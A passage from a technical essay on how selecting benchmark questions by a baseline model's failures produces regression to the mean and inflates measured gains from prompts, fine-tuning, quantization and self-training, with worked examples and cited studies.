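If an evaluator only ever uses one exact prompt, the baseline's 0% in the worked example correctly describes what the model does with that prompt. It is misleading as a measure of the model's ability on those questions, or when it is compared with a result from a different prompt. Fine-tuning or steering can leave the prompt unchanged, so some of the original noise may carry over into the second run. The margins would then regress by less than (1 − r) × d.

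### From Galton's families to change scores

Francis Galton described the effect in 1886 in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. He compared the heights of 930 adult children with the average heights of their parents, after scaling up the women's heights to match the men's. The children of unusually tall or short parents were on average only two-thirds as far from the population mean as their parents. Galton's explanation was that children also inherit from more distant ancestors, whose average height is close to the population mean.

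Galton also found regression in the other direction in the same data. The parents of unusually tall or short men deviated from the average only a third as much as the men did. This pattern follows from selecting on one of two imperfectly related measurements. It does not require a process that acts on the second measurement, since children cannot have changed their parents' heights. Similarly, if the evaluator chose the questions with the lowest margins in the second run, the first run would look better on those questions.

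Medical researchers face this problem when they treat patients because of a high or low reading. *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only people chosen by their first reading. A hard subset likewise contains only questions chosen by their first measurement. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Computing the regression to the mean effect?* applies a formula from that article to people who scored 40 or less on a scale with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15. With a reliability of 0.65, their average would rise from 33 to about 42 on a second measurement, which is above the cut-off of 40.

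A similar bias affected ImageNet-v2, a new version of a standard image-recognition test. Crowd workers judged whether each candidate picture matched its label, and pictures were then chosen so that their share of positive votes matched the original test's. Models scored about 12 points lower on the new version. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that some of the chosen pictures had received high votes by chance, so they asked 40 new workers about each picture. The new pictures had received 73% positive votes in the first round, against 71% for the originals, but in the second they received 80.7% against 85.2%. After correcting for this bias, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 points of the drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

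Researchers have also studied whether change depends on the starting value, for instance whether animals with low heat tolerance gain more from acclimation. Fontanari and Santos (2025) show in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* that if the true change does not depend on the starting value, plotting change against the first measurement gives an expected slope of r − 1, not zero, where r is the measurement's reliability. With a reliability of 0.65, the slope is −0.35, so a question whose first margin was one unit lower gains on average 0.35 units more. An evaluator should therefore expect larger gains on low-margin questions even from an intervention that does nothing.

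In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found this kind of pattern after sampling ten answers to each question from both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Llama 3 gave at most two right answers on 454 of the questions analysed. Of these, 163 showed a reliable improvement with Llama 3.1 and none showed a reliable decline. Of the 187 questions on which Llama 3 gave at least eight right answers, 105 reliably declined and none reliably improved. Cacioli attributes the direction of these changes to regression to the mean, but also sees real differences between the models, such as a loss in physics. The counts exaggerate the pattern somewhat because the analysis left out questions that both models always got wrong. A question with no right answers from Llama 3 was therefore included only if Llama 3.1 got at least one right.

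Fontanari and Santos also point out that one measurement before a treatment and one after it are not enough to estimate the size of the measurement error. Likewise, an evaluator who runs a language model once before a modification and once after it cannot tell from those runs how much of a gain on low-margin questions is regression to the mean. The evaluator also needs an estimate of r from another source, such as repeated measurements of the unmodified baseline under different prompts.

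## How much do a model's margins change when the model has not improved?

When unmodified models are tested repeatedly, many individual results differ from one run or prompt to the next, even when the total score barely changes. Li and Ni gave 15 small open models the 2,365 four-option questions in ARC-Easy under 32 prompt configurations, which combined four instruction wordings, four option orders and either zero or two solved examples. They recorded whether each model answered each question correctly under each configuration and estimated reliability from these results.

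### One prompt is a poor guide to which questions are hard

The highest reliability of a single configuration for any model was 0.65, the value used in the earlier worked example. The lowest was 0.04, for two models that scored close to random guessing, because their correct answers gave little information about which questions were easy. On three other benchmarks, with 11 of the models, reliability never exceeded 0.62.

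A stable total score can hide this. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B varied by only 1.1 percentage points across the 32 configurations, yet its reliability was 0.65. If right answers count as 1 and wrong answers as 0, the regression formula implies that a question the model fails under one configuration has a probability of accuracy × (1 − reliability) of being answered correctly under another. The last column of the table shows this probability for four of the models.

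| Model | Average accuracy | Range across configurations | Reliability of one configuration | Failed questions expected to be right under another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2% | 1.1 points | 0.65 | 34% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.5% | 2 points | 0.65 | 30% |
| Falcon3-3B | 87.1% | 4 points | 0.55 | 39% |
| Falcon3-1B | 76.2% | 4 points | 0.51 | 37% |

Qwen2.5-7B gets about 90 of the 2,365 questions wrong under a typical configuration. Under another configuration, it would get about 30 of those right and a similar number of other questions wrong.

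Averaging over many configurations gives a much more reliable measure of difficulty. If one configuration has reliability r, the average of K configurations has reliability Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r), which is 0.98 for r = 0.65 and K = 32. Li and Ni found that the 32-configuration average had a reliability of at least 0.85 in every model that scored above chance. The two weakest models reached only about 0.55, because there was little consistent difference between questions.

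These figures probably understate the reliability within a single setting, because changes caused by the number of solved examples are counted as noise. This matters most for Llama-3.2-3B, which had a reliability of only 0.34 and whose accuracy fell from 88.5% to 67.7% when the prompt included two solved examples.

The figures also describe correctness, which is a cruder measure than a margin. Correctness changes when a margin moves from 0.1 to −0.1, but not when it falls from 5 to 3. Margins can therefore be more reliable than correctness. If margins follow a normal distribution, as in the earlier worked example, a correctness reliability of 0.65 at about 84% accuracy corresponds to a margin reliability of about 0.88. The model's accuracy on the lowest tenth of questions would then rise from 0% to about 18% on the second measurement, rather than to 43%. The worked example may be about right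 for a less consistent model such as SmolLM2-1.7B, which averaged 76% accuracy. Its correctness reliability of 0.43 converts to a margin reliability of about 0.66.

### Running the same prompt twice

Li and Ni's scoring was deterministic, but long written solutions can vary between runs of the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Gains*, a study of whether language models can improve by training on their own answers. As a control, they ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation.

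This copy answered the same 200 mathematics problems in two runs, giving one greedy answer to each problem per run. In the second run, it missed 9 problems it had solved in the first and solved 6 it had missed, so the verdict changed on 7.5% of problems. In two repeats of the whole comparison, the verdict changed on 8.0% and 4.5% of problems. An evaluator comparing a model before and after training could easily mistake such changes for effects of the training.

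The main cause was batching, in which a server processes several requests together. Batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the rest of the solution may then differ. Xu and colleagues found that 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two runs with 64 requests in progress at once, but only 4 changed between two runs with one request at a time. Those 4 changes could come from other customers' requests on the same server or from variation in the underlying software.

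The problem seems much smaller when a model answers in a single step. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested a 421-million-parameter model that takes a question with its options and returns a probability for each option. Rerunning it at full precision with different batch sizes and row orders changed none of its 2,294 decisions. A long written solution probably varies more because it has many more points where a rounding difference can change a token.

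Sampling each problem many times gives a steadier result than one greedy answer. Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem in each run and calculated the solve rate, the share that were correct. One of the 9 apparent losses was a number theory problem with a solve rate of 90% in both runs. One of the 6 apparent gains was an algebra problem whose solve rate fell from 13% to 2%. By solve rate, one of the 200 problems was a loss and none was a gain.

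The difference was larger on problems that the model solved about half the time. To find these, Xu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 10,999 problems and kept 1,163 with solve rates near 50%. The verdict on the untrained model changed for 18.9% of them with single greedy answers, but for only 0.8% with solve rates averaged over 128 answers. Part of the reduction came from a rule that, after the first run, counted a problem as changed only if its solve rate crossed to the far side of a band from 41% to 59%. Without the band, the solve-rate method recorded 83 changes, or about 7% of the problems.

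The same researchers also looked at the strictest form of selection by failure, which keeps only problems the model has never solved. The untrained model attempted each of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition 128 times and never solved 25 of them. In another 128 attempts per problem, it solved 7 of those 25 once each. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts.

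Requiring two correct answers before calling a problem newly solved would remove all 7 cases, but some problems can meet that requirement without any training. Xu and colleagues had 11 independent evaluations of the untrained model, which allowed 110 before-and-after comparisons. On average, 17.6% of the unsolved problems gained at least one correct answer, and 5.8% gained at least two. The one-answer measure ranged from 0% to 36.4% across comparisons. Three runs of a self-training method scored 36.4%, 16.7% and 19.2% on this measure, so it could not distinguish them from the untrained model.

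### Why near-ties flip

A small modification can also change a model's answers without improving the model. The 2024 quantization study by Dutta and colleagues covered six methods and seven benchmarks. Up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong, but accuracy typically moved by no more than 2 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

This happened because wrong answers were much less stable than right ones. It would otherwise be surprising, since most answers were right to begin with and a wrong answer has only one correct option to move to. When Llama2-70b answered questions from the MMLU benchmark, its first choice led its second by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantizing the model with one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Typically, more than a third of the wrong answers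 that changed became right. On a subset of only the questions the model had answered wrong, this quantization would therefore raise accuracy by at least 4 percentage points, because there would be no right answers to lose.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, describe such changes with an additive-noise model. Suppose two options have a margin m, and a modification adds random noise to it. The noise averages zero and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, called the noise scale. The preferred option changes if the noise pushes the margin past zero. The probability of this is

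P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An exact tie has a 50% chance of flipping. The chance is 31% at a margin of half the noise scale, 16% at one noise scale, 2.3% at two and 0.1% at three.

Among the six invented questions near the start, with a noise scale of 1, the formula gives question 3 (unsigned margin 0.05) a 48% chance of flipping, question 2 (0.69) a 25% chance, and question 6 (2.89) a 0.2% chance. The formula includes only the two leading options, so it leaves out the small chance that a third option overtakes both.

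Shewale and colleagues tested it on reward models, which score answers so that other systems can choose among them. Each of their 2,985 benchmark items has a better and a worse answer, and the margin is the difference between the two scores. They quantized eight reward models to 4 bits by several methods, for 30 combinations of model and method. They measured how much quantization changed the margins on half of the items, estimated σ from those changes, and used it to predict the share of flips in the other half.

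The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, and Shewale and colleagues do not explain why. It was right about where flips would be concentrated, as between 89% and 100% of them occurred at margins below two noise scales. One model's accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, but 119 of its decisions flipped, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better.

The researchers also tested three general language models as judges. Each model's margin is the difference between its logits for the answers A and B, averaged over both orders of the responses. This setup is closer to a multiple-choice test, and here the formula sometimes predicted too few flips.

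| Model | 4-bit method | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Qwen3-0.6B | NF4 | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Reward model based on Qwen3-8B | NF4 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B as judge | Round-to-nearest | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | NF4 | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | Round-to-nearest | 23.6% | 37.6% |

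Two of the six combinations of judge and method had more flips than predicted. The worst case was Qwen2.5-3B with round-to-nearest, which moves each weight to the closest value the format can store. Judges' answers sometimes flipped at margins of three to five noise scales, where almost none would flip if the noise were normally distributed. So an answer with a large margin can still flip if a modification disrupts the model badly enough.

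Margins predict which answers will flip better than they predict how many will. Across the reward-model benchmark, a flipped item had a smaller margin than an unflipped one about 93% of the time. Dividing by σ cannot improve this ranking, because it divides every margin by the same number. Counting flips in a sample predicted the flip rate better than the noise formula did. With 200 items for calibration, the formula's prediction for the remaining items was off by 2.35 percentage points on average, while the flip rate among those 200 items was off by 0.99 points.

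Khan and Tiwari found a similar pattern in their small decision model. With 4-bit rounding, a flipped decision had a smaller original margin than an unflipped one 91% of the time. A simple formula based on margins predicted flip rates on new items to within 1.1 points for rounding, but its error reached 9 points after more drastic changes such as deleting layers. The additive-noise model probably works reasonably well for small, scattered disturbances, but poorly for modifications that change how the underlying model works.

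### Do the same questions stay fragile?

A list of near-ties would be more useful if the same questions remained near-ties after the model changed. Khan, L and Misri (*Bits or permutations?*, 2026) tested this with two small models and 1,200 questions, 300 each from ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. They showed each question with its options in eight orders and measured how often the chosen option differed between two orders. A question is fragile if its answer changes often. They repeated the measurement after rounding the models' 16-bit weights to fewer bits.

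The table shows how closely fragility at each precision matched fragility at 16 bits. The last column converts the reported overlap figures into the share of the most fragile quarter at 16 bits that stayed there after rounding. If the two lists were unrelated, the share would be 25%.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Correlation with fragility at 16 bits | Fragile quarter retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
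| Qwen3-0.6B | 16-bit | 49.4% | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8-bit | 48.7% | 0.95 | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4-bit | 35.1% | 0.20 | 31% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16-bit | 67.4% | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8-bit | 67.0% | 0.97 | 89% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4-bit | 61.8% | 0.64 | 53% |

The near-perfect match at 8 bits suggests that eight option orders are enough to measure fragility consistently. The low correlations at 4 bits therefore mostly reflect real changes in which questions are fragile. Averaging over more prompts would not restore the original list, because the questions' stable values changed with the weights.

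Qwen3-0.6B is an extreme case. Rounding to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by 14 points and left it choosing option A 78% of the time, whatever A contained. On the questions with the widest margins at 16 bits, its answer had almost never changed with the option order, but at 4 bits it differed in 51% of the pairs of orders. Qwen3-1.7B is better evidence of what happens to a model that still works reasonably well. It lost less than 6 points of accuracy, and the share of pairs with different answers in its widest-margin group rose only from 2% to 17%, but nearly half of its fragile quarter was still replaced.

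Khan and colleagues also made two copies of the smaller model by adding random noise to its weights, with the same average strength as the 4-bit rounding error. Fragility in one copy correlated only weakly with fragility in the other (0.15). An evaluator who selects near-ties with a 16-bit model cannot assume they will be near-ties for a heavily quantized version.

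## How does the selection distort the measured effect of an intervention?

Choosing questions on which the baseline did badly usually makes an intervention look better than it is. The gain on those questions combines the intervention's real effect with a rebound that would have happened even if the intervention improved nothing. The rebound is larger for interventions that disturb the model more, so it can also bias a comparison between two interventions.

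### Real effect and rebound

The measured gain is the intervention's score on the subset minus the baseline's score in the run that selected the questions. Splitting this gain requires a third number, the baseline's average score on the same questions under acceptable prompts that played no part in the selection. This is the fresh baseline score:

measured gain = (intervention − fresh baseline) + (fresh baseline − original baseline)

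The first bracketed term is the real effect on these questions, and the second is the rebound. Suppose the new prompt in the opening example scores 60% on the 293 questions. The usual prompt scored 41.3%, so the measured gain is 18.7 points. If other reasonable wordings of the usual prompt average 55%, then 13.7 points of the gain are rebound and 5 are the real effect.

According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, regression to the mean is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme without an equivalent comparison group. An evaluator who reports only the 41.3% and the 60% has no such group.

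The rebound is harder to separate from the real effect when the intervention keeps the original prompt, as fine-tuning and steering often do. The rebound is then smaller, so subtracting the fresh baseline score could also remove part of the real effect.

### Why harm disappears from view

An intervention can make right answers wrong as well as wrong answers right. If the baseline answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, then

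change in accuracy = (1 − a) × share of wrong answers corrected − a × share of right answers broken

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a study of commonsense questions that contain a trap, uses a decomposition of this kind because a change in total accuracy does not show how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. On a subset where the baseline gets every question wrong, *a* is zero and the second term disappears, so the intervention cannot score worse than the baseline, no matter how many right answers it turns wrong on other questions.

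Qwen3-4B answers 1,000 ARC-Challenge questions correctly and 172 incorrectly. If a new prompt corrected 30% of the wrong answers but made 5% of the right ones wrong, the model would gain about 52 correct answers and lose 50, so its accuracy on the full test would barely change. On the 172 questions it originally got wrong, its accuracy would rise from 0% to 30%.

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, measured both sides of such an exchange. They had a model pause while solving a math problem, ask a question and rewrite its current step using the answer, which usually came from a copy of the same model. In one setting, a trained monitor decided when to intervene. In another, the model asked questions at regular intervals in nearly every case. The table averages their published results separately for cases the baseline's majority vote got wrong and cases it got right.

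| When the model asked questions | Cases wrong at baseline | Cases right at baseline | All these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the monitor detected a problem | +7.4 points (277 cases) | −7.4 points (262 cases) | +0.2 points |
| At regular intervals | +6.9 points (356 cases) | −2.3 points (1,330 cases) | −0.4 points |

A test on only the baseline's failures would have shown a gain of about 7 points in either setting. Luo and colleagues conclude that the intervention was as likely to harm correct solutions as to fix incorrect ones.

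Even that may overstate the questions' effect in both directions. The baseline's answers determined which cases counted as wrong, and they seem to have also provided the starting accuracy. If the model had simply tried again, some wrong cases would have improved and some right ones would have got worse. The last column is a better guide because the baseline's answers did not determine which cases it includes.

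A gain on failures can still be worth studying. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested a way to repair a model's internal values after a reworded question caused an error. The model had answered the original questions correctly, and only 27 of 621 eligible rewordings led to what the study counted as a strict failure. The paper presents its positive result on failures as evidence of "a local effect in a subset, not a generally beneficial intervention". This is reasonable, since a repair that works on those 27 could still do harm on the other 594.

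### Disruptive interventions look better

The rebound depends on how much the intervention rearranges the margins. One way to measure this is the correlation between the margins before and after it. The correlation is 1 if the new margins match the old ones apart from a uniform shift or stretch, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

In the earlier worked example, the margins had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the baseline scored 84% on the full benchmark and 0% on the lowest tenth. Suppose interventions A and B both leave that mean and standard deviation unchanged. The model still scores 84% on the full benchmark with either one, so neither is an improvement. A barely disturbs the model, and the resulting margins have a 0.95 correlation with the baseline margins. B disturbs it more, and the correlation is 0.65.

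If the correlation is ρ, a question with baseline margin *x* has a new margin with mean 2 + ρ(x − 2) and standard deviation 2√(1 − ρ²). For a question at the cut-off of −0.56:

- Under A, the new margin has a mean of −0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so the chance of a right answer is 24%.
- Under B, the chance is 59%, as in the earlier calculation.

Averaged over the whole subset, A scores about 7% and B about 43%. For a benchmark the size of ARC-Challenge, the subset would have 117 questions, of which A would answer 8 correctly and B 51. An evaluator who left out the baseline's 0% and compared only A and B would still see B ahead by more than 35 percentage points.

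On all 1,172 questions, A corrects about 36 wrong answers and makes about 36 correct answers wrong, while B does each about 95 times. The hard subset contains some of the corrections but none of the new errors, so the intervention that changes more answers scores higher on it.

The bias can even make a harmful intervention look better than a helpful one. Intervention C in the next table raises the average margin by 0.5 and disturbs the model as little as A does. Intervention D only adds random noise to each margin, as in the additive-noise model that Shewale and colleagues tested on quantized reward models. This noise lowers the correlation to 0.65.

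| Intervention | Correlation with baseline margins | Accuracy on full benchmark | Accuracy on lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the run that selected the questions) | 1.00 | 84% | 0% |
| A: small disturbance, no benefit | 0.95 | 84% | 7% |
| B: large disturbance, no benefit | 0.65 | 84% | 43% |
| C: small disturbance, real benefit | 0.95 | 89% | 20% |
| D: random noise only | 0.65 | 74% | 27% |

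D lowers the model's score by 10 points on the full benchmark but scores higher than C on the hard subset. The top row is the extreme case, because the run used to select the questions correlates perfectly with itself and so shows no rebound.

These correlations are within the range that real modifications produce, at least in one small model. Khan and Tiwari fitted straight lines to predict their decision model's margins after modification from its margins before. Their results imply correlations of 0.85 to 1.00 for rounding the weights, and 0.51 to 0.91 for deleting layers, removing parts of layers or setting weights to zero. If an evaluator compared a rounded model with one that had lost several layers, on questions the original had failed, the choice of questions would favor the second model.

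A low-confidence subset also contains most of the flips. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined four quantized versions of a decision model called Clef-flash. The original model gave its first choice a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86% to 100% of each version's flips. On such a subset, a difference between two versions may mostly reflect how many answers each one changed.

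Selecting by unsigned margin reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the two-option version of the worked example, the baseline scored 55% on the tenth of questions with the smallest margins. A would score about 58% on them and B about 68%, so B's spurious lead falls to roughly 10 points.

### When the bias cancels

The rebound cancels in a comparison of two interventions if both disturb the baseline's margins by the same amount. In the example, two harmless interventions, each with a correlation of 0.65, would both score about 43%, so a large difference between two interventions with that correlation would suggest a real difference on those questions. Two new prompts of similar length and style may disturb the margins by nearly the same amount, but a rewritten prompt and a weak steering vector probably do not.

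Crossover trials in medicine, which give each patient both the treatment and the control in separate periods, rely on similar reasoning. According to *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, on pain trials in rheumatic disease, regression should be similar under both conditions. The paper also describes an exception, in which a patient who enters the first period during a flare may improve more in that period than in the second, whatever the treatment. Comparing an intervention with the run that selected the questions is a worse problem, because the low confidence readings used to select them also serve as the control.

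The bias is also small if the baseline's chance errors had little influence on the choice of questions. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested whether misleading hints changed models' answers. For each model, it counted a question as hard if fewer than a quarter of the other models answered it correctly, so the model's own answer did not affect the classification. Some bias could remain if an awkward phrase misled several models at once. Correctness correlated at 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of models in that study, probably because models find many of the same questions hard and also share some chance effects.

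### A self-training study with two exams

The best direct evidence comes from *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, November 2026), which graded the same trained models on a hard subset and on a fresh exam. The study trained Qwen3-4B to predict what short Lua programs print. In each round, the current model wrote programs and predicted each program's output four times. A program joined the training pool if at least one prediction was wrong, and the Lua interpreter supplied the correct output.

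Schröder then trained a fresh adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the whole pool. The pool held 300 programs in round one, 900 in round two and 2,100 in round three. Schröder ran this procedure four times, changing only the random seed.

The first exam had 889 programs from 25 templates. The untrained model had failed all four sampled attempts at each program, although it got 12 right under the settings later used for grading. After round one, the four runs answered 92, 118, 121 and 131 correctly. A significance test on each run gave a p-value below 10⁻²¹.

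Schröder later wrote a second exam with 2,340 programs from 78 templates, without using the untrained model's answers to choose them. The next table compares average accuracy on the two exams.

| | First exam (chosen failures) | Fresh exam | Change on fresh exam, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.3% | 8.3% | |
| After round one | 13.0% | 8.7% | +0.4 points (−1.6 to 2.3) |
| After round two | 19.0% | 13.8% | +5.0 points (2.6 to 7.9) |
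| After round three | 24.6% | 16.7% | +2.9 points (1.1 to 5.0) |

The first round's gain on the fresh exam is indistinguishable from zero, so the first exam made that round look much better than it was. The later rounds did improve the model.

The tiny p-values do not rule out selection bias. The test assumes that gains and losses are equally likely if nothing has improved, but the untrained model had only 12 right answers to lose on the first exam. Over the four runs, the models gained 422 right answers in round one and lost 8. They started round two with many more right answers, then gained 320 and lost 107. In round three they gained 354 and lost 153.

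The fresh exam showed the losses that were missing from the first. After round one, accuracy fell by 37.1 points (about 72 answers) on the 194 programs the untrained model had answered correctly and rose by 3.8 points (about 82 answers) on the rest. Schröder calls this a sign of regression to the mean and attributes most of the first exam's round-one gain to selection.

Rerunning the untrained model would not have revealed the problem. When Schröder reran it on the first exam, the results for all 889 programs were the same. Training changes individual answers much more than a rerun does. One retraining on identical data with another seed gained 87 programs on the fresh exam and lost 57, a difference large enough to pass the same significance test. Average accuracy across all four retrained models was almost unchanged at 16.9%.

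But selection may not explain the whole difference between the exams. Round one corrected about 12% of the untrained model's wrong answers on the first exam and 3.8% on the fresh exam. Both figures cover only questions the untrained model had failed, so a rebound affects both. Requiring four failures in a row should, if anything, have made the rebound smaller on the first exam.

The templates are a likely reason for the remaining gap. The fresh exam includes the original 25 templates but adds many others, and the first round of training may really have helped with some of the original ones. This could be checked by testing the models on new programs from those 25 templates, chosen without regard to the untrained model's answers.

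### Model versions and close votes

Replacing a model with a newer version is an intervention that can change its answers to many questions. Cacioli's April 2026 study, which compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, also compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Qwen 2.5 gave at most two right answers out of ten on 273 of the analysed questions. Of these, 82.8% improved reliably with Qwen 3 and none declined. Qwen 2.5 gave at least eight right answers out of ten on another 218 questions, and 81.2% of those changed reliably, mostly for the worse.

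The new version probably reacted differently to the wording of many questions, which produces the same gains at the bottom and losses at the top as luck in sampling the ten answers. Luck cannot explain most of this. Each model's scores had a reliability of at least 0.966 under the fixed prompt, so another ten answers from the same model would have given nearly the same result. But in the Qwen comparison, half of the questions that changed reliably moved by at least nine answers out of ten.

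Cacioli also found changes by subject that regression to the mean does not explain. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 both improved in economics and psychology, but Llama 3.1 improved in law and got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. Cacioli did not choose the subjects by how well the old versions had scored, so regression within a subject should raise about as many scores as it lowers. A net loss in one subject therefore suggests a real difference between the versions.

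The evidence for real changes is stronger for Llama than for Qwen. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes would appear by chance. Llama's 321 improvements and 270 declines both exceeded 229, the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts. For Qwen, the 95th percentile was 299, which the 306 improvements barely exceeded and the 254 declines did not reach.

Gains on low-margin questions can also fail to carry over to new questions when the intervention can lower accuracy as well as raise it. The video system in *Answer Self-Consistency with Margin-Triggered Question Re-Arbitration* took ten votes on each question and re-examined the low-margin questions, where the vote was close. The table shows accuracy for several definitions of "close".

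| Questions examined again | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.73% | 81.16% |
| Lead of 0 votes | 73.23% | 80.85% |
| Lead of at most 1 vote | 73.23% | 80.85% |
| Lead of at most 2 votes | 72.83% | 78.09% |

The best validation gain was half a percentage point, or 5 of 1,001 questions, and every setting lowered accuracy on the test set. Chance alone could explain the smallest differences. With a limit of one vote, the system re-examined only 66 validation questions and 12 test questions.

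The two sets also contained different kinds of question. More than a third of the 66 validation questions were about depth and distance, but none of the 12 test questions appeared to be, according to labels that another model assigned. The results show that a gain on one low-margin group is weak evidence of a gain on the next, but they do not isolate regression to the mean. The developers submitted the version without the second look.

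### Perhaps the intervention really does help uncertain questions

A large gain on low-margin questions could also be real. An intervention that adds a little to every signed margin changes an answer only if the correct option was narrowly behind. In the worked example, a uniform increase of 0.5 corrects the answers to 62 questions (5.3% of the benchmark), all near-ties.

That argument supports selecting near-ties, but not questions with the lowest signed margins. The lowest tenth contains only questions with margins below −0.56, so the uniform increase of 0.5 would score 0% on the hard subset, while intervention B, which has no benefit, scores 43%.

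*Reinforcement Inference* (2026) provides some evidence that a real effect can be concentrated on uncertain questions. Its method asks the model a question again when the first answer has low confidence, which happened on 61% of 12,032 questions. This raised accuracy over the full set by 23.31 points, while asking every question again raised it by 23.63 points. The total gain cannot be a rebound from selection, because both figures cover all the questions.

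Rebound could still make the gain look somewhat smaller on confident questions and larger on uncertain ones. Asking again improved accuracy on the confident questions by less than one point. If the real gain were equal in both groups, rebound would have to have lowered accuracy on the confident questions by about 23 points, which seems unlikely. The confident answers may have left little room for improvement.

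A gain that rises as confidence falls therefore fits both explanations. Khan and colleagues make a related point about answers that flip. Their link between small margins and unstable answers is partly built in, because they measure the margin on the same model whose answers they check for changes. A rebound can also occur without any intervention. In Xu and colleagues' study, the untrained model solved problems it had earlier failed 128 times.

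Additional measurements could separate the explanations, because each predicts different results.

| Additional measurement | If the gain is only rebound | If the intervention helps uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline on the selected questions under other acceptable prompts | Scores about as high as the intervention, if the disturbance is similar | Scores clearly lower |
| A meaningless change that disturbs the margins equally | Produces about the same gain | Produces a smaller gain |
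| Gains after sorting questions by a separate baseline run, with a further baseline run as the comparison | No larger on uncertain questions | Still larger on uncertain questions |
| Answers corrected and broken over the full benchmark | Roughly equal numbers | More corrected than broken |

For steering, the meaningless change could be a random direction. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* compared each intervention with four random directions, adjusted to match the intervention's size and to have a similar effect on the size of the affected component's output. An evaluator should also check how far each direction moves the margins, because changes of equal size inside a model can affect its answers very differently.

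The third measurement would help most with the steering results of Liu and colleagues, whose method gained 2.6 points overall and 14.4 points on the twentieth of questions where the baseline was least confident. If those questions were selected using confidence scores from a separate prompt, and the baseline's accuracy on them were measured in a third run, any gain above 2.6 points would be much harder to attribute to rebound.

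## How does the selection distort rankings of different models?

A hard subset puts the model used to choose its questions at a disadvantage. Close relatives of that model share part of this disadvantage, more than unrelated models do. A ranking on the subset therefore partly reflects how closely each model resembles that model. In ARC-Challenge, an early case, the retrieval solver used to help choose the questions scored far lower on them than a close variant did.

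### Equal models, unequal scores

In the earlier worked example, the selecting model scored 84% on the full benchmark, and the evaluator kept the 10% of questions where that model's signed margins were lowest. Suppose two other models also score 84%, with the same mean and spread of margins. One is a close relative of the selecting model, and its margins correlate at 0.80 with the selecting model's. The other comes from a different developer, and its margins correlate at 0.50. Both correlations are invented. The table also includes the selecting model under a new prompt, with a correlation of 0.90, which is close to the margin reliability estimated earlier for a consistent model.

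| Model | Correlation with the selecting margins | Full benchmark | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting model, original run | 1.00 | 84% | 0% |
| Selecting model, new prompt | 0.90 | 84% | 15% |
| Close relative | 0.80 | 84% | 28% |
| Unrelated model | 0.50 | 84% | 56% |

The rise from 0% to 15% is regression to the mean. The remaining gap between 15% and 56% comes from questions that are hard for the selecting model under almost any prompt, perhaps because its training data had little on a topic. Many of these questions are easy for the unrelated model. Every model has weak spots like these, but the subset concentrates on the selecting model's. If the evaluator had selected with the unrelated model, that model would have come last.

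This effect can outweigh a real difference in ability. An unrelated model that scored 74% on the full benchmark would score about 40% on the subset and rank ahead of the close relative, even though the close relative scored 10 points higher on the full benchmark.

A hard subset need not distort scores in this way. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, work out when a score on a harder test still reveals the score on the original one. They measure a question's difficulty by how often a range of earlier models got it wrong. A model's overall score is then

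score = sum over difficulty levels of (share of questions at that level × accuracy at that level)

Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and a model scores 90% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, or 70% overall. An evaluator makes a harder test by randomly drawing 20% of its questions from the easy half and 80% from the hard half. The model's expected score falls to 58%, but its expected accuracy on each type of question is unchanged, so the evaluator can recover the 70% by weighting the two types equally. If the evaluator instead picks hard questions that this model failed, the model's accuracy on hard questions falls too, and reweighting cannot correct for that. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues, whose experiments used image classifiers, warn that choosing questions that earlier systems failed can contaminate a benchmark.

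### An experiment with 18 selecting models

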